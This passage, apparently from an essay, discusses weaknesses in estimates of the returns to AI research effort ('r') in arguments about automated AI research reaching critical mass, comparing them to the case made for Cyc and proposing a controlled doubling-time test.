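The estimates share a weakness with the argument for Cyc. Lenat and Feigenbaum had no data from the part of their curve where learning was supposed to speed up. Likewise, the estimates of r come mostly from years when people did the research, and the models assume that AI labour will have the same effect as more human labour did. AI systems doing research might run out of good ideas sooner because they all think alike, or they might find kinds of improvement that people missed.

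Units are also a problem, as they were when the measure of Cyc's size changed from frames to assertions. Efficiency can refer to training a model or to running one, and research can include computing power or leave it out. These choices move r across the threshold without any change in the world. The threshold is always 1, but an author disappointed by one result can still choose another definition of r.

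Nobody can yet say whether AI has reached critical mass. Leading companies keep adding chips and staff, so their overall progress will not provide a clean test. A company could run a small test by holding a team's staff and computing power constant, letting AI do the research, and timing several successive doublings of efficiency. If each doubling took longer than the last, that would be evidence that r is below 1 for that kind of research, however fast the company as a whole was progressing.
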